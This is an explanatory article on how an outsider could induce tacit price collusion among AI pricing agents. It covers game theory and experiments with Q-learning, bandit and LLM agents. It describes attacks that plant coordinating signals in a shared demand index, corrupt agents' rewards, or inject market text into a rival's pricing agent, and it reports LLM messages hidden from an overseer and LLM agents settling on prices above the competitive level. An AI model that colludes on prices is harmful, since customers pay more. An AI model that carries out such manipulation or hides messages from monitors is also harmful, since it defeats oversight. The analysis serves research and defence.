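# How an outsider can induce tacit collusion among AI agents

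## What does it mean to induce collusion among AI agents from outside?

Companies that sell online can let an AI agent, a program that chooses actions on its owner's behalf, set their prices. When several such agents compete in one market, they can end up keeping prices above the competitive level without being told to and without exchanging messages. Economists call this tacit collusion, and they first studied it among human managers. In induced collusion, an outsider who owns none of the agents causes it on purpose.

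Suppose a handful of rival shops sell the same headphones, and each shop's AI agent reads the same public index of consumer demand before setting the day's price. Someone who controls the index starts making it jump by a recognisable amount on some days. Over the following weeks, the agents start raising their prices on those days. Each shop profits because the others raise their prices too, and customers pay more for the headphones than they would if the shops competed. The shops have made no agreement, and nobody has broken into their systems or told an agent what to charge.

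### The pricing game

In economics, a game lists the players, the actions open to each, and the payoffs, which are what each player gains from the combination of actions that all of them choose. Here the players are agents. Some are simple learning algorithms, and others are LLM agents, which are driven by a large language model. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, describe an LLM agent as a model that repeatedly plans a step, acts through the tools available to it and observes the outcome. Assigning payoffs to an agent requires only that its choices be coherent, not that it have desires. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026), which applies the economics of incentives to AI agents, uses "AI preferences" as shorthand for such coherent choices.

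In the pricing game, two sellers, A and B, each choose a High or Low price at the same time. The numbers are their profits.

| | B sets High | B sets Low |
|---|---|---|
| A sets High | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 2, B earns 15 |
| A sets Low | A earns 15, B earns 2 | A earns 5, B earns 5 |

If B sets High, A earns 10 with High and 15 with Low, so Low is better by 5. If B sets Low, A earns 2 with High and 5 with Low, so Low is better by 3. Low is therefore a dominant action, one that is best for an agent whatever the others do. The table is symmetric, so Low is dominant for B too. Two agents that meet once and choose well both set Low and earn 5 each, although they would earn 10 each if both set High.

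Both Low is also the only Nash equilibrium of the game, meaning a combination of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own alone. If both sellers charge High, either gains 5 by cutting its price. If only one charges High, it gains 3 by cutting. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, but one in which the public benefits when the players betray each other. High is a supracompetitive price, above the one that competition in a single round would produce, and customers pay the difference.

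*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey from the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes collusion as secretive cooperation between two or more parties at the expense of others. It is explicit if the parties communicate and tacit if they do not. The survey acknowledges that it is hard to ascribe intent to collude to a basic trading algorithm, so for AI agents the term has to refer to how they keep prices high, regardless of their internal processes. Reid and colleagues give an example from an online marketplace. Each sales agent finds that rivals match any price cut, which erodes everyone's margin, but often follow a price rise, so undercutting is no longer profitable. This requires repeated interaction, because in a single round rivals cannot respond to a price cut.

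### Mechanism design with a hostile designer

Game theory usually takes a game and predicts what the players will do. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) describes mechanism design as the reverse, in which the designer fixes a desired outcome and asks which game would lead self-interested players with private information to produce it. The field goes back to Leonid Hurwicz in the early 1970s. A standard example is the sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidding what the item is worth to you is then a dominant action, because your bid affects whether you win but not what you pay. The designer doesn't bid, but sets the payoffs, the information or the rules under which the players pursue their own interests.

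The theory doesn't require the desired outcome to be good. *AI Agent Traps*, a paper that Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind posted on SSRN in March 2026, catalogues ways to attack AI agents through the content they read. One of its six classes of attack, "systemic traps", targets many agents at once. Here the attacker engages in what the paper calls adversarial mechanism design, "purposefully structuring the information landscape to force agents into a destructive equilibrium".

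Tacit collusion is one of their five systemic traps. The attacker embeds signals in an environment that the agents share. These signals serve as a correlation device, which means that several agents base their actions on them and so make matching choices without communicating. Their examples are a subtly manipulated public demand index and a particular pricing pattern on a dominant platform, either of which could serve as a signal to competing pricing agents. They expect the trap to work better when the signal is more precise and more frequent.

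Franklin and colleagues also claim that the attacker keeps plausible deniability. They do not say why, but the obvious explanation is that indices contain errors, platforms change prices for many reasons, and whoever planted the signal never named a price to anyone. The shops have an excuse too, since their agents only read public data. For the deniability claim, the paper cites Cass and Shell's 1983 article on "sunspots", signals that move a market although they carry no information about it. That article bears on how the trap could work, but not on whether anyone could prove who set it.

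A signal can influence agents but not force them, because it leaves their payoffs unchanged. In a single round of the pricing game, Low earns 5 or 3 more than High whatever the index shows, so an agent that chooses well ignores the signal. A signal matters only when several outcomes would be stable once reached, because something then has to determine which one the agents reach. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of the field, lists this kind of design under the economists' term "information design", in which the designer chooses what the agents know.

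The evidence for the trap is also weaker than its description suggests. Franklin and colleagues cite experiments by Calvano and colleagues (2020) and by Klein (2021), in which independent learning algorithms came to sustain prices above the competitive level. Those algorithms responded to one another's prices, and no third party planted anything for them to find. The experiments therefore support the claim that agents can collude without exchanging messages, but they don't show whether an outsider can start the collusion.

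The paper describes systemic traps, along with traps for human overseers, as "a more theoretical attack surface" expected to emerge as agent economies grow. It identifies certain content-injection and behavioural-control traps as the better-understood threats. Franklin made a stronger claim on X, where, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*, he wrote that the attacks "aren't theoretical" and that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks. The paper cites no demonstration of an outsider inducing tacit collusion, so its more cautious wording fits that case better.

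An attacker who inflates the demand index can raise prices without inducing collusion. If the agents take the index at face value, each raises its price because the data point to customers who will pay more, and it would do the same if it had no rivals. This is deception of several agents at once, and its effect should fade as they learn the true demand from their sales. A colluding agent, by contrast, can know demand perfectly and still keep its price high because of how its rivals would respond to a cut. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes in a footnote that decisions can become correlated through a common cause, and that correlation is necessary but not sufficient for agents to work together. If all the agents' prices rise after the index jumps, the cause could therefore be either deception or collusion.

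### The attacker and its powers

The motives that Franklin and colleagues list for agent traps in general are covert product endorsement, theft of private data and the spread of misinformation by states. None of these has much to do with high prices, but several kinds of outsider could benefit if other people's agents colluded. A platform that takes a percentage of each sale might gain, provided that sales do not fall too far as prices rise. A firm that sells a substitute could charge more once the colluding sellers raised their prices. An investor with shares in those sellers would profit, and so might a manufacturer whose competitor buys parts from them. These candidates are inferred from who would gain, and no known case supports any of them.

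The owners of the targeted agents may also gain, which is unusual for a security problem. Reid and colleagues observe that algorithmic collusion typically benefits the organisation that deploys the agent, while harming consumers and the integrity of the market. They conclude that rules binding all participants must mandate controls, because everyone in a position to stop collusion voluntarily profits when it succeeds. A company would want to know if its agent was leaking files, but it may prefer not to investigate an agent whose collusion has raised its profit margins.

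An outsider can induce collusion without breaking into the agents' system. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026), a study of trading systems built from several agents, distinguishes a "data adversary", who plants manipulated content in web sources that the agents read, from an adversary who tampers with the prompt of an agent inside the system. In its weakest form, the outsider who induces collusion is a data adversary. It cannot rewrite the agents' code, model weights or instructions, and it does not set prices itself. It can influence the agents only through what they read, what their owners earn, or what the agents record as earnings.

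Power over signals means controlling something that all the agents read. This takes few resources if the attacker already publishes the data. It leaves every payoff unchanged, so it can only steer agents among outcomes that they would sustain anyway.

Let *u*(*a*) be what an agent's owner earns when the agents choose the combination of actions *a*. An attacker with power over payments can change the game by promising a transfer *t*(*a*), which makes the payoff *u*(*a*) + *t*(*a*). If the bonus for High is large enough, Low is no longer dominant. This is ordinary mechanism design. The designer in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* also commits in advance to a schedule that attaches a reward to each action. The agents have to find the promise credible, though, and the attacker may have to pay.

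An attacker who controls the rewards an agent observes leaves the owner's earnings at *u*(*a*) but feeds the agent *u*(*a*) + *d*(*a*), where *d*(*a*) is a distortion. The agent then learns to play a game whose payoffs differ from the real ones. The attacker needs no budget for bonuses but has to intercept the agent's feedback, which will usually take more access than editing a public index. Franklin and colleagues discuss only signals in their account of tacit collusion, and they place corrupted rewards in a different class of trap, one that targets an agent's learning. They cite work by Sasnauskas and colleagues (2025) in which an adversary who corrupts a fraction of the rewards can systematically degrade an agent's returns.

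An outsider's power over signals, payments or rewards can cover some of a cartel's tasks. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) lists five, taken from Wikipedia: coordinating on the scheme, monitoring compliance, punishing cheats, controlling the growth of outside supply and avoiding inspection by customers and authorities. A shared signal can coordinate the members, and payments can replace punishment because either gives a member a reason not to undercut. But none of these powers keeps a new seller with a cheaper product out of the market.

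Defenders can intervene in much the same ways. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes a framework by Foxabbott and colleagues (2023) for preventing collusion by changing agents' actions, observations or rewards, though they tried only a few such interventions, in toy games.

### Neighbouring attacks

Prompt injection plants instructions in content that an agent reads, and succeeds when the agent follows them. Induced collusion needs no instructions, so a filter that looks for commands would not detect it. Lee and Park (2026), in *Market Signal Injection*, show that text without instructions can move prices a long way. In their simulated markets, a seller alters the market information that reaches a rival's LLM pricing agent by reformatting prices, reordering entries or adding a sentence of commentary. They suggest that a seller could do this through an intermediary that formats the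 data. They score markets on an index where 0 is the Nash equilibrium profit and 1 is the highest joint profit. When both of two sellers ran on GPT-4o, a remark about stagnating demand started a price war, taking the score from 0.61 to −1.88. The attacker also competes in the market and edits only one agent's input to disrupt it, so the result concerns sabotage between rivals. Even so, agents may also respond in the wrong direction to a signal planted by someone trying to organise a cartel.

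Hidden messages are a different problem, because the agents do communicate. Language models can conceal a message inside innocent-looking text, a practice called steganography. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reports an experiment by Motwani and colleagues (2024) in which GPT-4 got covert messages past an overseer 26% of the time. A good enough monitor could in principle find such a message, but there is no message to find when agents merely read the same index.

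In a Sybil attack, one actor joins the game under many fake identities. Franklin and colleagues mention attacks on navigation apps in which invented drivers steer real ones into a single chokepoint. A mechanism designer, by contrast, stays out of the game. This distinction is less clear if the "pricing pattern on a dominant platform" comes from a shop that the attacker secretly runs, because the attacker is then also a player. Congestion traps, another of Franklin and colleagues' systemic traps, also use a shared signal, but there the agents rush for the same scarce resource and spoil it for themselves, whereas colluding agents profit from acting together.

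Spontaneous collusion, which arises from the agents' own learning or reasoning, is the hardest kind to distinguish from induced collusion. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* notes that language models acting as pricing agents reach supracompetitive prices without any instruction to collude, as simpler trial-and-error learning algorithms did before them. High prices after a planted signal are therefore, by themselves, only weak evidence that the signal caused collusion. The attacker's effect is the difference between what the agents charge with the signal and what they would have charged without it, which is zero if they would have settled on High anyway.

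## When does collusion without communication hold together?

The sellers in the pricing game can collude only if they meet repeatedly. If B looks at A's last price before setting its next one, A earns more today by undercutting but may lose profit later. Whether the agents can keep prices at High without exchanging messages depends on whether the later loss outweighs the immediate gain.

An agent's discount factor, *δ*, measures, from 0 to 1, how much it values profit in the next round relative to profit in this one. With a *δ* of 0.9, a profit of 10 counts as 9 today if it comes in the next round, and as 8.1 if it comes in the round after that. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a survey for the European Commission by Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), derives a firm's discount factor from the interest rate *R*, as 1/(1 + *R*). An AI agent's discount factor depends on the objective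 its owner gives it. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied it by prompting LLM agents to maximise profit over a longer or shorter horizon.

### Punishing a price cut

Suppose both agents start with High and keep to it as long as neither has ever set Low. After any Low, both set Low forever. Economists call this strategy grim trigger. An agent that sticks to High earns 10 in every round, which is worth 10/(1 − *δ*) today. An agent that undercuts earns 15 once and 5 in every later round, which is worth 15 + 5*δ*/(1 − *δ*). Sticking to High is at least as good if

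10/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 15 + 5*δ*/(1 − *δ*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* gives 10 ≥ 15 − 10*δ*, so *δ* must be at least 0.5. The same steps with any payoffs of this kind give the general condition:

*δ* ≥ (deviation payoff − collusive payoff) / (deviation payoff − punishment payoff)

For the pricing game, that is (15 − 10)/(15 − 5) = 0.5. Collusion gets easier as the gain from a price cut shrinks or the punishment gets harsher.

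A threat deters only if the agents would carry it out. Here they would, because if A expects B to set Low, A earns 5 by setting Low and only 2 by setting High. Neither agent gains by abandoning the price war alone.

Patient agents do not need to punish forever. Suppose they set Low for a fixed number of rounds after a cut and then return to High. The agent that cuts gains 5, then loses 5 in each round of punishment because it earns 5 instead of 10. At a discount factor of 0.9, one round of punishment is a loss of 4.5 in today's terms, so undercutting is still profitable. Two rounds are a loss of 5 × (0.9 + 0.81) = 8.55, which makes undercutting unprofitable. A two-round punishment requires more patience than a permanent one, because it deters a cut only if *δ* is at least about 0.62.

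A price war also hurts the agent that starts it to punish a defector. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, point out that players who can renegotiate after a defection may agree to skip a punishment that harms them all, and a player who expects this has less to fear from cheating. They find that in many games this limits how much cooperation the players can sustain. Agents that cannot message each other would find it harder to renegotiate, so their threats may be more credible.

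The agents also must not know which round is the last. In a known last round, neither agent has future profits to lose, so both set Low. They then have nothing to lose by setting Low in the round before, and so on back to the first round. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, note that people nonetheless seem likely to cooperate in long games with a fixed end. One explanation is that each player suspects the other might not be maximising its payoff. A constant risk that the market will disappear harms collusion less than a known end date. It works like a lower discount factor, so a 10% risk per round reduces a discount factor of 0.9 to 0.81.

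Keppo and colleagues' experiments fit the prediction about patience. Two patient agents, built on the open-source model DeepSeek-R1, settled on prices about 22% above the competitive level, while two short-sighted ones priced competitively. When a patient agent was paired with a short-sighted one, prices were about 10% above the competitive level. The experiments don't show that the agents made anything like the calculation above, and Keppo and colleagues don't claim they did.

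### Many outcomes can be stable

*A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) showed that the logic of the pricing game applies to other repeated games. If the players are patient enough, they can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than a Nash equilibrium of the single round does, by threatening to return to that equilibrium if anyone deviates. Fudenberg and Maskin extended the result to harsher punishments. In their version of the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than the worst the others could force on it. This is always true for two players, and it is true for three or more under a technical condition that lets the players reward those who punish.

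In the pricing game, B can hurt A most by setting Low, which leaves A with 5. Patient agents can therefore sustain any pattern of prices that gives each of them more than 5 on average. They could both set High in every round, or only in every second round. They could also take turns undercutting each other, each earning 15 and 2 in alternate rounds, an average of 8.5. Compared with a price war, an agent whose turn it is to set High gives up 3 now and gains 10 in the next round, so this pattern holds if 10*δ* ≥ 3. Agents with a discount factor of 0.4 could sustain this pattern, although they are too impatient to keep both prices High.

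However patient the agents are, it is also an equilibrium for both to set Low in every round. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) finds a similar range in a game where the cheapest seller takes the whole market. When that game is repeated over many rounds, its approximate equilibria range from the lowest possible price to the highest.

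Economists can list such outcomes, but they can say little about which one an industry will reach, or whether it will collude at all, as Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge. The agents face the same difficulty. If both are setting Low and A moves to High alone, A earns 2 instead of 5 until B follows, so each would rather the other went first. Managers in a cartel can settle this by talking, but agents that can't talk need some other reason to move in the same round, which an outsider can supply.

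The reason doesn't have to concern the product. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, mention a "phases of the moon" system that determined which firm got to bid low in the high-voltage switchgear industry. Every bidder could see the moon, and it carried no information about switchgear. Fudenberg and Maskin likewise let their players base their actions on a public randomising device, a simple case of correlated equilibrium.

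### When rivals' prices are hidden

Grim trigger assumes that each agent sees what the other charged. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, argued that the main task of a cartel is to detect secret price cuts. A seller who gives discounts to many customers will probably get caught. If a rival has a 1% chance of learning about each discount, it has a 63% chance of learning about at least one in 100. A few discounts to large buyers are safer, so Stigler expected collusion to work better against small customers.

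If the rivals don't hear of a discount, they have to infer it from lost customers, who may have left for other reasons. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this with a dice game in which you expect to lose 15 of 50 rounds but lose 20. That could be bad luck, but losing 400 of 1,000 rounds at the same odds could hardly be. The losses are about 1.5 standard deviations above the expected number after 50 rounds and almost 7 after 1,000. Agents that make many sales a day can gather that much evidence quickly.

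Stigler calculated how many customers a seller could take from a rival before the rival became suspicious. In a market with 100 buyers, 95% of whom normally return to the same seller, a cheat could take 4.4% of a seller's average sales from each rival if there are three sellers, and 4.2% if there are ten. But with ten sellers the cheat has nine rivals to take customers from, so its total gain is about 38% of average sales, compared with about 9% with three sellers. Governments remove the uncertainty about who has cut prices when they open sealed bids in public, a procedure Stigler called "the ideal instrument for the detection of price-cutting".

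Green and Porter worked out how a cartel could survive when its members can't tell cheating from bad luck. In their model, firms choose how much to produce and see only the market price, which also moves with hidden changes in demand. The firms restrict production until the price falls below a trigger level, then compete for a fixed period before restricting production again. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) point out that Stigler had described the opposite case, in which prices are private and quantities public.

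In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows that a low price came from weak demand, but they start a price war anyway. If they didn't respond to low prices, each firm could overproduce without consequences, and collusion would collapse. Price wars can therefore occur in a market while collusion is working.

Ivaldi and colleagues present a simpler version by Jean Tirole, a co-author. Two sellers share a market, and in some rounds demand vanishes. A seller that sells nothing can't tell whether its rival undercut it or there were no customers, so it starts a price war either way. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10% chance that demand vanishes, their formula implies that price wars must last two rounds to sustain collusion. The sellers would then spend about a sixth of their time in price wars, even though neither ever cheats. At a 30% chance, the wars must last four rounds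 and take up more than half the time. Above about 44%, no price war is long enough to sustain collusion.

Green and Porter's cartel needs a number that all its members watch. In their numerical example, a trade association publishes weekly prices, and a ten-week price war occurs about once a year. They chose values close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s. The firms also have to know the trigger price and the length of the war. Green and Porter thought it natural to assume an explicit agreement on these, though they considered a tacit one logically possible. Their model is therefore better evidence that collusion can last when prices are hidden than that agents would start colluding without communicating.

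### What makes collusion easier or harder

Ivaldi and colleagues compare markets by the lowest discount factor at which collusion holds. Their base case has two sellers of identical goods who split the collusive profit equally. A seller that slightly undercuts the other takes the whole profit for one round, and the price war that follows leaves both with no profit. The threshold is therefore (1 − 1/2)/(1 − 0) = 0.5, the same as in the pricing game. The table changes one feature of the base case at a time.

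| Change to the base case | Lowest discount factor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *n* sellers | 1 − 1/*n* | 0.8 with five sellers |
| Sellers can change prices only every *T* rounds | (1/2)^(1/*T*) | 0.91 with seven rounds |
| One seller has lower costs, by an index *g* of the gap | 1/(2 − *g*) | 0.625 if *g* is 0.4 |
| In each later round, a competitor enters with probability *e* | 1/(2 − *e*) | 0.67 if *e* is 0.5 |
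| Demand is randomly above or below average by a fraction *f* | (1 + *f*)/(2 + *f*) | 0.6 if *f* is 0.5 |

More sellers make collusion harder because each gets a smaller share of the collusive profit, while a seller that undercuts still takes the whole market. Keppo and colleagues found prices 36% above the competitive level with three patient LLM agents, 11% with four and 3% with five. Prices were higher with three sellers than with two (22%), which the formula wouldn't predict, although three agents took longer to settle. *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion*, a study of LLM agents bidding in simulated auctions, also reports collusion in small groups and competition in larger ones.

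Regulators seem to have a similar picture of human firms. *Tacit Collusion, Firm Asymmetries and Numbers* (Davies, Olczak and Coles, 2007) examined merger cases and found that the European Commission treats tacit collusion as rare and largely confined to two firms of similar size. By contrast, Davies and Olczak report that prosecuted cartels had six members on average, often of very unequal size. They caution that this evidence is indirect. The difference may arise because talking helps larger and more uneven groups coordinate. If so, an outsider who provides a substitute for talking could bring about collusion in markets where it would rarely arise by itself.

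Frequent price changes help sustain collusion because a seller that undercuts the others has less time to profit before it is punished. Ivaldi and colleagues give the example of the US government, which bought vaccines in bulk to break up collusion. Larger, less frequent orders made undercutting more profitable and delayed retaliation. Pricing agents can have the opposite effect by changing prices more often. At an interest rate of 10% a year, a seller that reprices daily has a discount factor of about 0.9997 per round, so impatience will seldom prevent collusion unless the agent's objective is short-sighted.

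Transparency helps sellers catch a cheat. Figures for individual sellers reveal which one cut its price, whereas industry totals may not, and even detailed figures are of little use if they arrive late. When Keppo and colleagues gave one of two LLM agents less access to its competitor's past prices, the price increase fell from 22% to 7%.

Similar sellers collude more easily than different ones. A seller with lower costs loses less in a price war, since it can still make money at a price its rival can't match. The index in the table is twice the cost gap divided by the lower-cost seller's profit per item at the collusive price. If the sellers charge 20 and their costs are 10 and 12, the index is 0.4 and the threshold is 0.625. Giving the lower-cost seller a larger share of the market lowers the threshold to about 0.56, but the sellers then have to coordinate on market shares as well as on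 a price.

Differences between AI models don't always have this effect. Keppo and colleagues paired a larger model with a smaller one, and prices still rose by 21%. The larger model led and the smaller one followed, so the difference in size may have settled which should move first.

New sellers undermine collusion by charging less and attracting customers. The prospect of their arrival also makes the threat of a price war much weaker, because colluding sellers have less future profit to protect if competition is coming anyway.

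Fluctuating demand can work against the attack with the demand index. When demand is unusually high, undercutting wins more sales than usual, while the punishment falls on later days with ordinary demand. If the agents believe a planted signal of high demand, they therefore have an extra reason to undercut on the days when the attacker wants them to collude. A signal that they recognise but don't mistake for news about demand would avoid this problem.

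### Selecting an equilibrium or creating one

An outsider's task depends on whether the target outcome, the combination of actions it wants the agents to play, is already an equilibrium. In Fudenberg and Maskin's example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, defecting in every round is the only equilibrium when the players' discount factor is below 0.5. At 0.5 there are many others, including one in which both players cooperate until one of them defects.

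Suppose two pricing agents with a discount factor of 0.9 are both setting Low. Neither has a reason to switch to High alone, although if both switched, neither would gain by undercutting the other. The outsider has to get them to switch to this equilibrium, which already exists. A shared signal may be enough, because no agent's payoffs have to change. But the agents must associate the signal with High and expect each other to punish a price cut, and the folk theorem doesn't explain how they would come to do either.

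Now suppose that the discount factor is 0.2. Undercutting gains 5, and even a permanent price war costs only 1.25 in today's terms. Each agent would do better by setting Low, however clearly a signal pointed to High. The outsider would have to change the game to make collusion an equilibrium. For example, it could pay each seller a bonus of 3 in every round that both set High. The collusive payoff would rise to 13, and the threshold discount factor would fall to (15 − 13)/(15 − 5) = 0.2.

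An outsider that runs the marketplace might create a collusive equilibrium without paying anyone, by letting sellers reprice more often or by keeping new sellers out. If collusion is unstable because rivals' prices are hidden, a feed that shows each agent what the others charged can make it stable, because cheating becomes easier to detect. A public index that only signals when to raise prices does not change the set of equilibria.

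After the outsider withdraws, agents that needed only a signal to reach High can stay there, because each would still lose by undercutting. But if the outsider had to create the equilibrium, undercutting becomes profitable again as soon as the bonus or the price feed stops.

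## Do AI agents collude without being told to?

According to the folk theorem, patient agents can keep prices high, but the theorem doesn't show that agents with no initial knowledge of their market will learn to. Economists have tested whether they do by letting pricing agents compete in simulated markets, first using simple learning algorithms and more recently LLMs. In most experiments, prices ended up above the competitive level although nobody had told the agents to collude. Researchers disagree about why. The reason matters to an outsider because an agent that keeps its price high to avoid retaliation responds to different influences than one that has misjudged its options.

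### Learning by trial and error

The early experiments used Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimates. Each row is a state, such as the prices that both sellers charged in the last round. Each column is a price the agent could charge now. The entry estimates the total discounted profit from charging that price in that state. A round has four steps:

1. The agent looks up the current state.
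2. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but occasionally explores by picking one at random.
3. It observes its profit and the new state.
4. It adjusts the estimate for the price it picked and leaves the rest of the table alone.

The adjusted estimate is

(1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit + *δ* × best estimate in the new state),

where *α*, the learning rate, is between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent plays the pricing game with a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.15. Both sellers have just set High, and the agent's estimates are 98 for High and 100 for Low, so it picks Low and earns 15. It is now in the state where it has undercut its rival. If its best estimate there is only 70, because the rival has tended to retaliate, the estimate for Low becomes 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × (15 + 0.9 × 70) = 96.7. The next time both sellers have set High, the agent will prefer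 High. It has learned not to undercut, although nothing in its table represents a rival with intentions.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let such agents compete in a market that later studies copied. Each item costs its seller 1. Customers choose between similar products or buy nothing, so a cheaper product attracts more of them but not all. With two sellers, the competitive price is 1.47, and the monopoly price, which maximises their joint profit, is 1.92. Per 100 potential customers, each seller makes a profit of 22.3 if both charge the competitive price and 33.8 if both charge the monopoly price.

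A seller that undercuts a rival charging 1.92 can earn at most about 41.2. Under grim trigger, collusion is therefore sustainable if the discount factor is at least (41.2 − 33.8)/(41.2 − 22.3), or about 0.39. Calvano and colleagues used 0.95, so the agents could easily sustain collusion if they could find it.

Calvano and colleagues found that the agents consistently learned to charge prices above the competitive level. After a price cut, the agents punished it for a limited time and then gradually returned to high prices, much like the patient sellers who fight a short price war instead of a permanent one. The result held when costs or demand differed between sellers, when the number of sellers changed, and under several forms of uncertainty.

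Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, had Q-learning agents set prices in turn instead of simultaneously. When only a few prices were available, the agents could learn collusive equilibria. As the number of available prices grew, prices increasingly cycled but stayed above the competitive level.

Learning of this kind is slow. In later experiments using Calvano and colleagues' procedure, Keppo and colleagues considered training complete only when an agent's preferred price in every state had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. That check alone would take 274 years for a seller that reprices once a day, and 69 days for one that reprices every minute. *Artificial Collusion*, a detailed critique of this research, concludes that Q-learning takes too long to learn collusive equilibria for them to matter to the firm's objective. It also objects that the experiments commit competitors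 to using the same algorithm. These are good reasons to doubt that ordinary shops collude through Q-learning, but they don't apply to agents that are trained before sellers start using them.

### High prices without punishment

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found that agents can end up cooperating even when they have no memory of their rival's prices and so can't retaliate against a price cut. Their Q-learning agents keep only one estimate per action, rather than a separate one for each outcome of the previous round.

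Two agents play a game in which each starts with $2 and decides whether to invest it in a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor *g*, between 1 and 2, and the agents split it equally. If *g* is 1.8, each gets $3.60 if both invest and $2 if neither does. If only one invests, the investor gets $1.80 and the other agent gets $3.80. Keeping the money is the dominant action for any *g* in this range, as Low is in the pricing game.

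Banchio and Mantegazza ran at least 100 simulations for each value of *g*, with agents that explored in 10% of rounds. When *g* was low, the agents learned to keep their money. When *g* was high, they invested most of the time, though both repeatedly stopped for a while. Banchio and Mantegazza call the mechanism spontaneous coupling.

In the pricing game, suppose both agents have been setting High for a while and, ignoring future profits, estimate that High is worth about 10. Occasionally one of them tries Low and earns 15, so its estimate for Low rises until it exceeds its estimate for High, and the agent switches to Low. Its rival now earns only 2 from High and soon switches too. With both at Low, each earns 5, and the estimate for Low falls fast because the agents update it in almost every round. At a learning rate of 0.05, a single round takes it from 10.2 to 9.94. The estimate for High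 barely changes because the agents now seldom play High, so it still reflects the rounds when the rival was also setting High. Once the estimate for Low falls below the estimate for High, both agents go back to High.

The agents are in effect comparing the payoff when both set High, which is 10, with the payoff when both set Low, which is 5. To see that Low is the dominant action, they would have to compare 10 with 15 for a rival that sets High, and 2 with 5 for a rival that sets Low.

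Agents can correct the error by exploring more often. For agents that begin with identical estimates, Banchio and Mantegazza show that cooperation can survive only if the exploration rate is below 1 − √((2 − *g*)/*g*). If *g* is 1.8, the limit is 0.67, and agents that explore in 10% of rounds prefer to invest about 99% of the time. If *g* is 1.1, the limit is just under 0.1, so agents with the same exploration rate learn to keep their money. Coupling also disappears if an agent updates its estimates for all actions equally fast, which it can do if it finds out what the action it didn't take would have earned.

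*The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) studies even simpler learners. The agents use bandit algorithms, which track each action's average earnings and balance using the best action so far against trying others. The agents don't know they have a competitor. Whether they end up colluding depends on how often both happen to take the same action in the same round, which Douglas and colleagues call synchronicity.

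In the pricing game, let *s* be the share of rounds in which the rival matches an agent's action, and suppose it is the same for both actions. High then earns 10*s* + 2(1 − *s*) on average, and Low earns 5*s* + 15(1 − *s*). If the agents act independently and choose each price half the time, *s* is 0.5, so High appears to be worth 6 and Low 10. Once *s* exceeds 13/18, or about 0.72, High appears to be worth more, even though the payoffs are the same and Low is still dominant.

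Two identical algorithms that involve no randomness always make the same choice, so *s* is 1. Douglas and colleagues prove that a pair of deterministic bandit algorithms always ends up colluding. This class includes the widely used upper-confidence-bound methods, which favour actions the agent has tried less often. Algorithms whose exploration fades over time sometimes collude, depending on which early choices coincided. Agents that never stop exploring at random do not collude in the long run.

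This last result seems to contradict Banchio and Mantegazza, whose agents also kept exploring at random. The results probably differ because the agents average their experience differently. Douglas and colleagues' agents give equal weight to every reward an action has earned, so each new reward changes the estimate more for actions they have rarely tried. That offsets the slow updating that coupling requires. Banchio and Mantegazza's agents use a constant learning rate, so their estimates for neglected actions stay out of date.

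Neither account refutes Calvano and colleagues, because only agents that remember their rival's prices can learn to retaliate. In a later exchange with other critics, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reaffirmed in *Algorithmic Collusion* that algorithms that explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies. The two mechanisms can be hard to tell apart from prices alone. If a rival permanently sets Low, an agent that can't retaliate will eventually set Low too, because that is its best response, and this might look like punishment.

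Douglas and colleagues conclude that preventing algorithms from reacting to competitors' prices may not prevent collusion. The attacker also has more options against learners that can't react to those prices. It wouldn't need to make a threat credible, because anything that led the agents to change their prices in the same rounds would make High look more profitable.

### Agents built on language models

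LLM agents need no training period in the market, because they already have whatever their models learned about business from text. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer placed LLM agents in Calvano and colleagues' market. Each round, an agent received its cost, a warning against very high prices, the notes it had written in the previous round, and a record of up to 100 past rounds showing both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they didn't mention collusion or that the competitor was a program. The agent had to work out from its sales how customers responded to prices.

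Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents compete on price for 300 rounds, and repeated this 21 times with each of two prompts. When the prompt mentioned that pricing below a competitor typically sells more, prices in the last 50 rounds averaged 1.69, or 15% above the competitive level. The other prompt instead repeated that the agent shouldn't undermine profitability, and it led to substantially higher prices, sometimes above 1.92, and to profits close to the maximum that two sellers could earn. When asked, agents given the second prompt also said that lower prices sell more, so the wording had changed their emphasis and not the information available to them.

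The result also held for a newer model. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment 21 times with GPT-5.2, using the prompt that had produced the higher prices. Prices averaged 1.79, with a median of 1.72. Each agent earned an average of 27.2 per round, somewhat closer to the competitive profit of 22.3 than to the monopoly profit of 33.8.

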